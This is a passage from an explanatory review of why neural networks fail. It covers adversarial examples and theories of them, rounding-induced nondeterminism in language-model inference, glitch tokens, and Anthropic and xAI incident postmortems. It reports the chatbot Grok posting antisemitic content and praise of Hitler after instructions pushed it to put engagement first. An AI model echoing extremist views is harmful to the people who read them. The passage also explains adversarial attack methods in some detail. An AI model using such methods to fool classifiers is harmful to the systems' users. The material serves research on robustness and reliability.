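The fixed rule gives the best evidence, although its scores are the lowest. In that collection, the visible content always points to the wrong answer. All the images labeled "cat" show dogs, so a network that had learned from visible shapes would call a real dog a cat and score close to zero. The network scored 43.7%, which means that the faint patterns added by the alteration also occur in ordinary photographs of cats and often outweighed the shapes.

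The computer scientist Eric Wallace objected that the new network had merely copied the old one, because the old network's responses had determined how the images were altered. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this description, but answered that only non-robust features could have passed between the networks this way, and that those features then helped the new network classify ordinary photographs. Something similar happens in subliminal learning, where a model passes on a trait through data with no visible connection to it.

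Hidden patterns also explain why images altered to fool one network can fool others, since networks trained on similar photographs learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues compared five network designs and found that those that learned better from the fixed-rule collection were fooled more often by images altered to fool the original network.

In a companion experiment, researchers rebuilt the training photographs to contain mainly the features used by a network that had been made robust by training on altered images. Ordinary training on the rebuilt photographs produced a fairly robust network, which suggests that much of the fragility comes from the data.

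Some adversarial examples don't depend on hidden patterns. Ilyas and colleagues cite a method by Preetum Nakkiran for altering images so that they fool one network but not others. A new network trained on these images learns nothing useful. The experiments by Ilyas and colleagues show that hidden patterns are one cause of fragility, but don't measure how much of it they cause.

People can sometimes see the patterns. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the changes that many networks produced for the same image. This canceled much of the noise and revealed recognizable shapes, including a frog.

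If a network relies on fragile patterns because they are useful, removing them should reduce its accuracy, and it often does. But Ilyas and colleagues also describe a case in which a classifier could be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, yet ordinary training still produces an accurate, fragile one. *Feature Averaging* proves something similar for a simplified setting, where training produces a network that uses non-robust features even though more robust ones are available. These cases count against the view that fragility is an unavoidable result of optimization, because training differently could make the model robust without reducing its accuracy.

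### Signal, noise or artifact

The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) that a pattern can predict a label without being a property of the object. He calls such patterns artifacts. A lens flare in a photograph indicates the position and brightness of a light, but its shape comes from the lens. While living in Germany, Buckner had visual migraines only when cycling through one particular forest, probably because of sunlight flickering through the trees. The jagged shimmer he saw perfectly predicted that he was in the forest, even though it wasn't a property of the forest.

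The patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found might likewise be artifacts of the way networks process photographs. Their usefulness doesn't rule this out, and neither does their transfer between networks, because networks of similar design could produce the same artifact, just as different cameras produce lens flare.

Buckner does not conclude that anyone should discard such patterns. Some may be real features that people cannot perceive. Many birds, for example, have a fourth type of color receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to people. Even an artifact can be good evidence for someone who knows how it arises.

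To tell the cases apart, Buckner proposes finding out which design choices produce which patterns and checking whether very different learning methods detect the same ones. Researchers can also intervene. Treating the migraine, for example, would not change a pattern that is really in the forest. Similarly, an engineer might remove an artifact by redesigning the network, but a pattern in the photographs themselves is harder to avoid because any training method that rewards only accuracy is likely to find it.

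### Superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples to the way a network stores its features. A layer with n dimensions can keep n features fully separate by giving each a direction at right angles to all the others. It can store many more if most features are absent from most images, but their directions then have to overlap. Researchers call this packing superposition.

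When feature i is active with strength aᵢ, the overlap leaves a false trace of feature j, of size

aᵢ × (overlap between the directions of i and j)

A network can learn to suppress traces below some threshold. Suppose a "cat" feature overlaps by 0.05 with each of 100 others, and the threshold is 0.2. If an ordinary image fully activates three of the others, they leave a trace of 0.15 on the cat feature, which the network suppresses. A change that raises all 100 by 0.1 leaves a trace of 0.5, so the network registers a cat. As in the linear argument, many small contributions add up, but here they come from features inside the network and can build up again at the next layer.

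Gorton and Lewis, of the interpretability company Goodfire, offer a theoretical argument and three experiments. They argue that superposition could explain six known facts about adversarial examples, including why the changes look like noise and why training on wrong labels works. They suggest that such training works because the changes contain jumbled combinations of features the network actually uses.

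In the first experiment, small networks were trained to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. The rarer the features were, the more of them the networks stored, and the more damage a worst-case change did, except that the damage dipped when the features had formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

A network of the same kind trained on altered inputs represented fewer features. The average overlap in an ordinary network was about twice that in a robust one.

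The last experiment used versions of ResNet18, a real image classifier, trained to withstand perturbations of different sizes. A sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs a layer's activity from a small number of features, made smaller errors on the more robust versions, as one would expect if they had less superposition.

The small networks are good evidence that crowding can cause fragility. The ResNet18 result is weaker, because nobody can yet measure superposition directly in a real network or adjust it. A robust network might also be easier to rebuild simply because it has fewer features.

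In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) argues that robust training first drops the fragile features, and the rest then have more room. In a similar 100-feature network, Elimadi made 70 of the features one thirtieth as strong as the other 30. Robust training dropped exactly those 70 at each of four levels of rarity, including two at which ordinary training kept all 100.

The setup made this outcome likely, since the changes used in training were several times larger than a weak feature's full strength. The features also did not predict any label, so a robust image classifier may not drop the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found. If it does drop them, the two accounts fit together. The hidden patterns would cause the crowding in the network, and the crowding would make them easier to disturb.

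Superposition should also be visible in single neurons, the network's calculating units, because each neuron in a crowded network has to represent several features. This fits the 2013 conclusion by Szegedy and colleagues that single neurons were no more meaningful than random mixtures of neurons. Gorton and Lewis add that neurons in robust networks more often match concepts people understand, which they attribute to reduced superposition. The account would look weaker if most neurons in ordinary, fragile networks turned out to respond mainly to one feature each.

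If most features had a neuron to themselves, there would be less overlap to exploit. That would rule out heavy crowding within neurons, but not a milder version of the account. A neuron that represents one thing when positive and another when negative holds a pair of opposite features, the arrangement that made Gorton and Lewis's small networks less vulnerable. The neurons in a language model also write their results into a shared channel with far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons, and features can overlap there even if they don't overlap within neurons. Finally, a neuron's main role describes how it responds to ordinary inputs. In the cat example, each overlap of 0.05 is too weak to count as a second role, but a hundred of them together still fool the network.

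A direct test would be to record an image classifier's neurons while an adversarial example fools it. If the error comes from many slight overlaps between features, superposition is the cause. If it comes from neurons responding normally to the faint patterns they usually detect, Ilyas and colleagues are right.

### Compression to a few features

A group at the University of Iowa thinks networks are fragile to small perturbations because their decisions use too little of the image. Xie, Yi and colleagues (2019) proposed this idea in *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers*. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) proved it for several simplified cases in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the later paper for 2026.

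They compare a network with a classifier that gives each input the label of the closest known example. In their simplest case, there are d examples, each a list of d random numbers with its own label. Any two examples are then at least about √(2d) apart, so this classifier stays correct until the input has moved about half that distance.

The network has to output 1 for the right label and 0 for every other label. A linear network can do this only by measuring the part of an example that lies at right angles to all the other examples. If each example consists of d numbers and there are d − 1 other examples, only one such direction exists. The example's component along that direction has a length of only about 1, while the whole example has a length of about √d. A change with a length of a few units is therefore enough to switch the label, however large d is. By contrast, when d is 150,528,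 the closest-example classifier withstands a change of length 274.

In general, a network's robustness depends on the angle θ between the direction in which the network is most sensitive and the direction of the nearest example with another label. If the sensitivity is about the same everywhere, the network withstands roughly cos θ times the change that the best classifier could, which is about a tenth at 84 degrees. Gao and colleagues tested this on small linear networks with 12 input values. In the 18 networks that met the theory's assumptions, the measured fraction averaged 0.36, compared with a predicted average of 0.33. They also report good agreement for networks trained on ImageNet photographs.

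The proof is about random numbers and does not settle the question for photographs. The closest-example classifier compares pixels, which is a poor way to recognize what a photograph shows, because two pictures of the same dog can differ in nearly every pixel. It is therefore not the best possible classifier for photographs, and nobody knows how robust the best one would be.

Gao and colleagues reject the hidden-pattern explanation. They argue that a fragile pattern may be part of a robust feature, so deleting it from the data would remove something a robust classifier needs. They also cite work in which networks trained on supposedly robust features still failed under stronger attacks. This is a serious objection to the companion experiment with rebuilt photographs, but it does not affect the wrong-label experiment, because a fragment of a robust feature can still be a real pattern that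 predicts the label.

An earlier paper from the Iowa group, *Derivation of Information-Theoretically Optimal Adversarial Attacks with Applications to Robust Machine Learning* (2020), suggests that networks compress because ignoring redundant detail helps them handle new images, though it also makes them less robust. This resembles Carlson and Doyle's trade-off, with the redundant detail corresponding to unused protection.

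Another kind of compression has a similar effect. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey and colleagues (2026) studied networks in which a few neurons or directions dominate the weights, making the networks easy to compress. The dominant directions also amplify worst-case changes to the input, and this weakness persists even when the networks are trained for robustness.

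### How much instability is unavoidable

Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin argue in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability* that some fragility would remain whatever engineers did. They begin with points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, with the northern half in class A and the southern half in class B. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n, and a typical point lies only about 1/√n from the equator. With 150,528 dimensions, that distance is about 0.0026. Almost every point is therefore a tiny step from the other class, and even a classifier that makes no mistakes will change its answer after that step.

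This depends on the points being spread over the whole sphere, but photographs occupy very little of the space of possible images. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates that photographs of one kind of thing vary in only about 20 independent ways. On a sphere with 20 dimensions, the typical distance to the equator is 0.22.

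Some of the proofs that Bastounis and colleagues review give more reason for hope. For any given network size, there are well-separated data on which every accurate network of that size is unstable, but a larger network can be both accurate and stable. Another proof shows that accurate stable networks and accurate unstable ones can have almost identical weights, so a robust network may exist but be hard to find by training.

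The University of Edinburgh's article concludes that the European Union's AI Act sets an "impossibly high bar" by requiring high-risk systems to be resilient against attack, if "resilient" is taken literally. The theorems alone don't justify that conclusion, because each assumes particular data or a particular kind of network. Small changes to photographs also interfere far less with people's ability to recognize them, so the photographs themselves can't be what makes recognition so fragile.

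Salvatore and colleagues trace the problem to images that never occur in nature. Starting from random noise, they collected images that a network assigned to a class with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, the images in one class varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions. Every possible image is close to a class that large. The results were similar for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its class for a string of gibberish was as large as its class for "a photo of a bedroom".

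Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional classes were more robust. The 90% confidence cutoff may account for part of this correlation. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about photographs they label correctly, so the cutoff excludes more of the inputs they would assign to each class.

### Where the explanations differ, and where robustness stands

Most of these explanations can account for the basic facts after the event, so it is more useful to compare the predictions unique to each.

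| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Linear addition | The score changes in a nearly straight line on the way to an adversarial example |
| Useful hidden patterns | Altered images with wrong labels teach a new network to label ordinary images |
| Artifacts of processing | Very different learning methods do not find the same patterns |
| Superposition | Reducing overlap makes a network more robust even if it keeps all its features |
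| Compression | The angle θ predicts how large a change a network withstands |
| Unavoidable instability | Every accurate classifier is fragile, whatever its design |
| Oversized classes | Networks become robust only as their classes shrink toward the dimension of real photographs |

The prediction about hidden patterns has the best record. It was surprising and could easily have failed, but it held for real photographs. The linear prediction failed. The prediction about superposition has some support from the small networks with opposite pairs, but testing it on a real classifier would require a way to control overlap.

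Salvatore and colleagues judged in March 2026 that networks were still "nowhere near as robust as human vision" after a decade of work. They tested an ordinary network that labels 94.78% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Its accuracy falls to 0% when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Training on altered images helps a great deal, but published scores for robust networks are upper limits on their true robustness, because a stronger attack may find changes that the standard ones miss. Even the most robust networks that Salvatore and colleagues examined had classes with far too many dimensions, and the images in a class began to make sense to people only when its dimension came close to that of real photographs.

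## The view that most such failures are ordinary engineering faults

Many failures of deployed AI products stop once an engineer finds and reverses the change that caused them. People who take the engineering view regard these cases as typical. Small mistakes have always caused large software failures. For example, one misplaced character can stop a whole program, and programmers respond by looking for the mistake. Adversarial examples differ in that nobody has found a line of code that causes them, and a decade of work has not removed them.

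The view is strongest for failures that someone has traced fully back to a cause, because anyone with access to the system can then test the explanation by undoing the supposed cause and seeing whether the old behavior returns.

Supporters of this view can accept that models are sensitive to small changes. They claim that this sensitivity rarely does harm until some component malfunctions, and that the solution is to repair that component. Even the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes partly from faulty scoring of the answers.

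### Rounding errors and near-ties

Rounding seems to fit this view poorly, because it happens even when the chip works properly and the code is correct. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ changes nothing, because near 10²⁰ the values in the standard 64-bit floating-point format are 16,384 apart.

Language models usually run on a much coarser 16-bit format called BF16, whose values just above 1 are 0.0078 apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the two small numbers are added first, their sum of 0.0043 is more than half the 0.0078 gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If the 1 is added earlier, each small number is less than half the gap and is rounded away, so the total is 1.

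Most of a network's computation consists of long sums like this one. A kernel, a small program for one operation on a graphics chip (GPU), spreads the sums over many processing units. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains how the number of requests in a batch changes the order of addition. A large batch contains enough sums to keep all the units busy, so each unit can add up a whole sum from start to finish. A small batch would leave many units idle, so the kernel cuts each sum into pieces, gives the pieces to different units and combines the partial totals. With four numbers, for example, it computes (a + b) + (c + d) instead of ((a + b) + c) + d.

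In September 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines showed that a language model's results vary with how many other people's requests arrive at the same moment. An identical batch gives an identical result every time. Many programmers, including by his own account the software developer Simon Willison (2025), had thought that results varied because the processing units finished in an unpredictable order, but that order usually doesn't affect the result.

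To test the diagnosis, they gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0, a setting at which the software always picks the most likely token, and got 80 different answers. They then replaced the kernels with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

The rounding differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues give an example from two runs on the same question. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the software picked "have", and the rest of the text depended on that word.

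Gond and colleagues measured how much of an answer such a flip changes. They sent 350 requests to a small Llama model one at a time, then again under a load of six requests per second, and compared the answers over 512 tokens. Typically the first few hundred tokens were identical. After the first difference, most pairs of answers had almost no matching tokens at the same positions. Comparing by position exaggerates the damage, since one extra word shifts all the later words, but the result does show that a single flip can change the rest of an answer.

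Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured token probabilities in four models on chips from NVIDIA and Huawei. Batching shifted a token's probability noticeably when it was between 0.1 and 0.9, and very little when it was close to 0 or 1. The shifts were about the same size in all four models, so if one model's answers change more than another's, that is probably because it has more near-ties between tokens or writes longer answers.

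Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on test scores by running four models on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They always took the most likely token, so in principle the set-up should not have mattered. For each model they calculated the standard deviation in accuracy across the 12 set-ups. The results on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition maths problems, were as follows, in percentage points.

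| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

FP16 also has 16 bits but uses more of them for the digits of a number, and FP32 has 32 bits. The two DeepSeek models reason at length before they answer, so they have more chances to reach a near-tie. The first model's answer lengths had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens.

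The 9% figure comes from a test of only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so it amounts to a typical deviation of nearly three problems. On MATH500, a larger set of problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only about 1 point, even though more than 90% of its answers diverged somewhere. The answers that rounding made wrong were roughly offset by those it made right.

For somebody chatting with an assistant, this is hardly a failure, since two answers that nearly tie are about equally good. But it harms people who need to compare results. A researcher who runs each of two models once may report an improvement that comes from the number of GPUs used. Averaging over many runs reduces the problem. When Yuan and colleagues picked tokens at random and averaged 64 runs, the first model's deviation between set-ups on AIME'24 fell to 0.4 points. Rounding differences also affect reinforcement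 learning, where one program generates a model's answers and another trains the model on them. If the two programs round differently, the model is in effect trained on answers from a slightly different model.

Engineers have several fixes, but each has drawbacks. Using FP32 throughout roughly doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues offer a compromise, LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits but computes in 32. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of its answers diverged.

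Adding numbers in a fixed order makes inference slower. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), Thinking Machines' first version took 61.5% longer than normal, while a new mode in the serving program SGLang took 34% longer on average. Across 50 trials, the normal mode gave up to 18 different outputs for one prompt, and the new mode always gave one. LMSYS still recommends the new mode mainly for debugging. Other papers give less favorable figures. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a loss of up to 52% of throughput in SGLang, and *CoRun* (2026) reports a loss of up to 74% for kernels that fix the order of addition. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a single request that needed a repeatable answer slowed a batch of 11 from 931 tokens per second to 415.

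Their own remedy is to generate tokens the fast way and recheck them in blocks of fixed size, which forces a fixed order of addition. If a token differs, the software goes back to the last matching token and continues from there. More than half of the requests never require going back, and the software skips the check for requests that don't need repeatable answers.

The repeatable modes are also incomplete. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested two such modes, each with two sets of kernels, to see whether results stayed identical to the last bit when they changed the batch, split prompts into chunks, fed a model's answer back to it as part of a prompt, or reused stored work from earlier requests. Three of the four combinations passed every test with one Llama model, but all four failed in every category with the small model Gemma3-4B. Qin and colleagues note that such a mismatch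 is not necessarily a bug for the intended use. They built an alternative and proved by computer that, under stated assumptions, its scheduling, storage and kernels cannot change the result. It passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, but it runs slower than the ordinary modes.

The fault is returning in new GPU kernels written by AI agents. Testers usually accept these kernels if they run fast and their output is close enough to a reference. Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, examined 83 published kernels of this kind and confirmed that 19 gave results that depended on the batch. They then added a check for this to three kernel-writing agents. Among kernels that were otherwise correct, the share without a confirmed violation rose from 68% to 92%, and the kernels kept 92% of their speed advantage. This result fits the engineering view, which expects tests to catch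 such faults without much loss of speed.

### Tokens missing from the training text

Developers build the vocabulary of a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, before they train the model. The usual method starts from single bytes, merges the pair of neighboring units that occurs most often in a sample of text, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. The sample is often smaller than the model's training text and separate from it. If a string is common in the sample but missing from the training text, the vocabulary will contain a token that the model has had almost no training on.

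Several examples come from Reddit. *SolidGoldMagikarp III glitch token archaeology* reports that SolidGoldMagikarp was a user there and traces other tokens, such as "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", to the code behind shopping websites. Willison (2023) describes GPT-4 misreading " davidjl" as "jndl" or "JDL". The string probably came from a user who had posted 163,477 times in a Reddit forum where members count upward together.

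Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found these tokens by accident, as they describe in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. They were grouping tokens by the similarity of their embeddings, the lists of numbers a model stores for each token, and the same few odd strings kept turning up near the centers of the groups. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it output "distribute", and for " TheNitromeFan" it output "182". An older GPT-3 model's replies included statements that it couldn't hear the question, spellings of unrelated words, and, in response to "StreamerBot", "You're a jerk."

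Rumbelow and Watkins put all 50,257 tokens through requests of this kind and found 374 that caused problems. About 241 were fragments of familiar words, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT completed to "physics". They called the other 133 or so "truly weird". Some tokens got different answers from one run to the next at temperature 0. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that a model without a clear continuation gives several tokens nearly equal scores, so that rounding errors determine which one it outputs. By February 14, 2023, ChatGPT no longer behaved this way, although other OpenAI models still did.

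The best evidence for the cause comes from models that share a tokenizer. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) confirmed only 10 badly trained tokens in GPT-NeoX 20B, whose developers used the same collection of text for the tokenizer and the model. They confirmed 178 in OLMo v1.7, which has the same tokenizer but was trained on different text. They also traced several long, badly trained tokens in the programming model StarCoder2 to a single document that repeated filler text.

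Their method of detection follows from how training works. Many training programs shrink all the weights slightly at each step, and only the data push them back up. The embedding of a token that never appears therefore drifts toward zero, and its length gives the token away. Some models use one table of embeddings both for reading tokens and for predicting them. There, training pushes all the unused tokens in a similar direction, so Land and Bartolo average the embeddings of tokens known to be unused, call the result u, and calculate for each embedding e

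distance = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖)

A distance near 0 means that the token points the same way as the unused ones.

They then test the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary with prompts that make a model almost certain to repeat an ordinary token. A token counts as badly trained if the model never gives it a probability of at least 1%. To check the 2% cutoff, they tested the whole vocabulary of OLMo, whose training data are public. They found 191 badly trained tokens, 175 of which were in the most suspicious 2%.

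Every model they examined had such tokens, typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. Their advice is routine engineering. Developers should build the tokenizer from text that resembles the training data, process both the same way, convert each token to text and back to find tokens that no input can produce, and check for neglected tokens after a small trial run.

A developer who finds these tokens after training can still repair most of them. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried the obvious method on two models, deleting the rule that creates each faulty token so that its text splits into smaller, familiar pieces. The share of faulty tokens rose from 17.2% to 18.9% in one model and from 11.9% to 12.7% in the other. Deleting the rule for "rastructure", for example, also stopped the tokenizer from building "Infrastructure", which had worked properly.

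Their better method works without changing the tokenizer. For each faulty token, a program searches in advance for the sequence of healthy tokens that spells the same text and gives the best behavior. When the faulty token appears in a prompt, the software swaps in that sequence. In one example, a model that read "fortawesome" as a single token described a game about building forts, and after the swap it correctly described a library of icons. Across ten models, the method repaired 85% of faulty tokens without breaking any healthy ones. It cannot repair a token if no other sequence spells the same text, which was the case for 5% of the faulty tokens in one Qwen model.

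Fan, Li and Li (2026) repair the model itself in *GlitchCleaner*. They train a small add-on, less than 0.1% of the model's size, and switch it on only when a prompt contains a faulty token. In their tests, the add-on repaired 87% of faulty tokens on average, but they had trained it on questions worded like those in the test. When Tang and colleagues tried it on their ten models, it repaired 71%.

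The two groups disagree less than they seem to about whether the problem is going away. Fan and colleagues found 2,539 faulty tokens in one version of a Mistral model and 1,020 in a later version, and attribute the drop to a larger training set. Tang and colleagues write that the problem persists in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, and report that 12% to 20% of the tokens in their ten models are faulty. But they use a far looser standard than Land and Bartolo, calling a token faulty if a model fails to repeat it, spell it, or count its letters. Between 15% and 29% of the tokens on their lists fail only the counting test, which a model may fail on a word it otherwise uses well.

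### Changed settings

Anthropic's two public postmortems give the most detailed account of how changes to a running product go wrong. They describe six changes that made its Claude models or the coding assistant Claude Code worse between August 2025 and April 2026.

| Change | Period | Effect | Why tests missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | From Aug 5, 2025; main fix Sept 4 | 0.8% of requests to one model, 16% in the worst hour | Quality tests did not run continuously on the live system |
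| Faulty configuration on one type of chip | Aug 25 – Sept 2 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code | No test looked for unexpected characters |
| New code for choosing tokens | Late Aug – Sept 12 | The most likely token sometimes vanished | The fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and models |
| Lower default reasoning effort | Mar 4 – Apr 7, 2026 | Users found the assistant less intelligent | Tests showed a slight loss, which the company accepted |
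| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | Mar 26 – Apr 10 | Forgetful, repetitive work | The fault appeared only in sessions left idle for over an hour |
| Length limits in the system prompt | Apr 16 – 20 | A 3% drop on one evaluation | The first set of evaluations was too narrow |

The misrouted requests show how a harmless change can make an older fault worse. On August 29, 2025, engineers routinely adjusted how the system distributed requests across its servers, and many more short requests went to the wrong ones. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code's users had at least one message misrouted. Because the other two faults were active in the same weeks, the complaints contradicted each other and did not suggest a single cause.

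Anthropic had already encountered the missing token in December 2024, when it found that its software for Google's TPU chips occasionally dropped the most likely token at temperature 0. The model calculated probabilities in 16 bits, but a default setting in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chip, let some steps run in 32. Two steps could then give different results for which token was most likely, and that token disappeared from the list. The engineers added a workaround.

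In August 2025 the engineers deployed a rewrite that corrected the mismatch, and they removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed. The workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens, which returned completely wrong results for some batch sizes. Whether the fault appeared depended on which operations ran before it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. The engineers switched to an exact method, which slowed the system much less than it once had.

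The deletion fault in 2026 came from a change meant to save money. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to discard its old reasoning once. Instead, it discarded reasoning at every turn from then on, so it had less and less record of why it had started the work. The change passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the fault hard to reproduce, and the company took more than a week to confirm the cause.

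Lowering the default reasoning effort was a different kind of mistake, because the software did what its developers intended. They wanted to stop the assistant from thinking for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Users could switch back to the higher setting, but most kept the default, so changing one value affected nearly all of them.

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler. In a public apology a few days later, xAI blamed an update to code outside the language model that had restored outdated instructions for about 16 hours. Its engineers tested the instructions and found the lines responsible, which told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending politically correct people, to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human in an engaging way. According to xAI,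 these lines led Grok to put engagement above its other values and to echo extremist views in surrounding posts. The company removed the instructions and published the new system prompt.

This is xAI's own account, and a company has reason to blame a stray update rather than a flaw in its model. It also does not explain why the model responded so extremely to a request for bluntness. Still, it fits the engineering view well because it specifies the lines, the date and the repair.

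Tests can also be misconfigured. In 2026, a setup error at Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for security risks, gave models internet access. The error was in the test environment, so changing the models' weights would not have corrected it.

### Repairs that came after the harm

In nearly all these cases, somebody outside the responsible team noticed the problem first. Glitch tokens are the clearest example. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" was in a vocabulary that dates from GPT-2 in 2019, and two researchers found it in 2023 while working on something else. Anthropic's engineers found the faults in their systems after users complained, and in both postmortems the company thanks those users for reports that helped isolate the causes. A supporter of the engineering view can answer that this is normal for software, but it means that the cause is found only after people have been harmed,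 which is little help where the first failure does serious harm.

The tests that these changes passed were not especially careless. One difficulty is that chance variation can hide a small drop in score. If a model solves 80% of the tasks in a test of 500, its score has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 2.5, so a drop of 3 points is barely larger than the noise. Misrouting 0.8% of requests is far harder to detect, since the score would fall by less than a point even if every misrouted answer were wrong. Anthropic concedes that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces the noise, but the rounding differences between set-ups add some back.

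The other difficulty is the number of combinations. Twenty on-or-off settings allow more than a million, and engineers test the ones they expect to matter. The deletion fault occurred only after a session had been idle for an hour. The token went missing only at particular batch sizes, and the length limits did harm only when combined with other changes to the prompt.

The published cases also make causes look easier to find than they are, because a company usually publishes a postmortem after it has found a cause. Even Anthropic's account leaves one question open, because its engineers suspected that the token-selection fault had affected the model Sonnet 4 but could not reproduce it there. They reversed the change anyway. Six changes at one company also cannot show how common such faults are.

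The evidence supports much of Carlson and Doyle's view. Many of the faults came from making a system faster or cheaper to run in ordinary conditions, and did harm in rare ones. Kernels add numbers in whichever order suits the batch, an approximate method replaced an exact one, and the software discarded old reasoning to save money. The speed that engineers lose when they make answers repeatable looks like the trade-off that the theory predicts. But the size of the trade-off is not fixed. By the time anyone checked, the exact method needed little computation, and the kernels in Bao and colleagues' experiment kept most of their speed. If better engineering can keep reducing these losses, the trade-off is a weaker constraint than the Bode integral, whose total engineers cannot change.

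Frank's argument fits the missing token even better. A workaround for one fault also protected the product from a second, so nobody had a reason to look for the second fault. When the engineers removed the workaround, that fault reached users. This is one case, and the faulty method did not decay under the workaround as Frank describes, but here too the product depended on a protection that nobody knew about.

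There is less support for the view that models respond to patterns people cannot see. Glitch tokens are evidence against applying it to every strange response, because the model has learned too little about these tokens, and no hidden pattern is needed to explain the result. The prompt changes support the view more. People read the length limits before release and saw nothing wrong with them. Engineers at both Anthropic and xAI found the harmful lines by experiment, which at Anthropic meant removing lines to measure the effect of each. This suggests that people are poor at judging which words will matter to a model, but it does not show that the model had learned a real pattern from its data.

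An engineering fix can remove a trigger without removing the sensitivity behind it. A server that always adds numbers in the same order will give the same answer to the same prompt, but the model's top choices are still nearly tied, and one extra space in the prompt may change which is selected. This hardly matters to someone whose product has stopped working, because reversing the change is enough to fix it, but it matters a great deal if new triggers appear faster than engineers can write tests for them.

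Better tools may help with that. After the deletion fault, Anthropic had two of its own models review the faulty code. Opus 4.6 missed the bug, but the newer Opus 4.7 found it when it could also see the related code.

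## Whether stronger models are less sensitive to irrelevant changes in their input

In 2024, Melanie Sclar and colleagues varied the spacing, capitalization and separators in prompts without changing their meaning, and found that a language model's test score could differ by up to 76 percentage points between formats, according to Sadrieh's *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026). Larger models of that period were no less sensitive. Sadrieh also cites Cao and colleagues, who found that scores varied slightly more between prompts for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-chat than for the 7-billion one. With its worst prompt, the larger version scored 9%, about 45 points less than with its best.

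A score can swing like this because the model's answers change or because the scoring software misreads correct answers that come in an unexpected form. Researchers disagree about how much each contributes.

### Scoring that mistakes form for content

Many tests score a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to each option's label as the next token, and picking the highest, instead of letting the model write an answer. This works when the model is about to write a label such as "B". If the prompt leads it to begin with "The correct answer is", every label has a tiny probability, and their ranking may have little to do with the answer the model would have given.

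In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each. The templates worded the instructions differently, labeled the options with letters or numbers, and asked for the answer in different ways. The researchers scored the results by conventional methods where they could. They also gave another language model each question, the correct answer and the tested model's full answer, and asked whether the two answers matched in meaning.

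On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2 scored from 25% to 90% under the conventional method, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so with some templates the method barely measured the model's ability. With a language model as judge, Gemma-2 averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became more consistent, with the average correlation between rankings under two templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means identical rankings.

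The judge's verdicts closely matched those of human annotators, so it was not simply lenient. Both methods gave steady scores on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, where the conventional software already recognizes different ways of writing the same expression.

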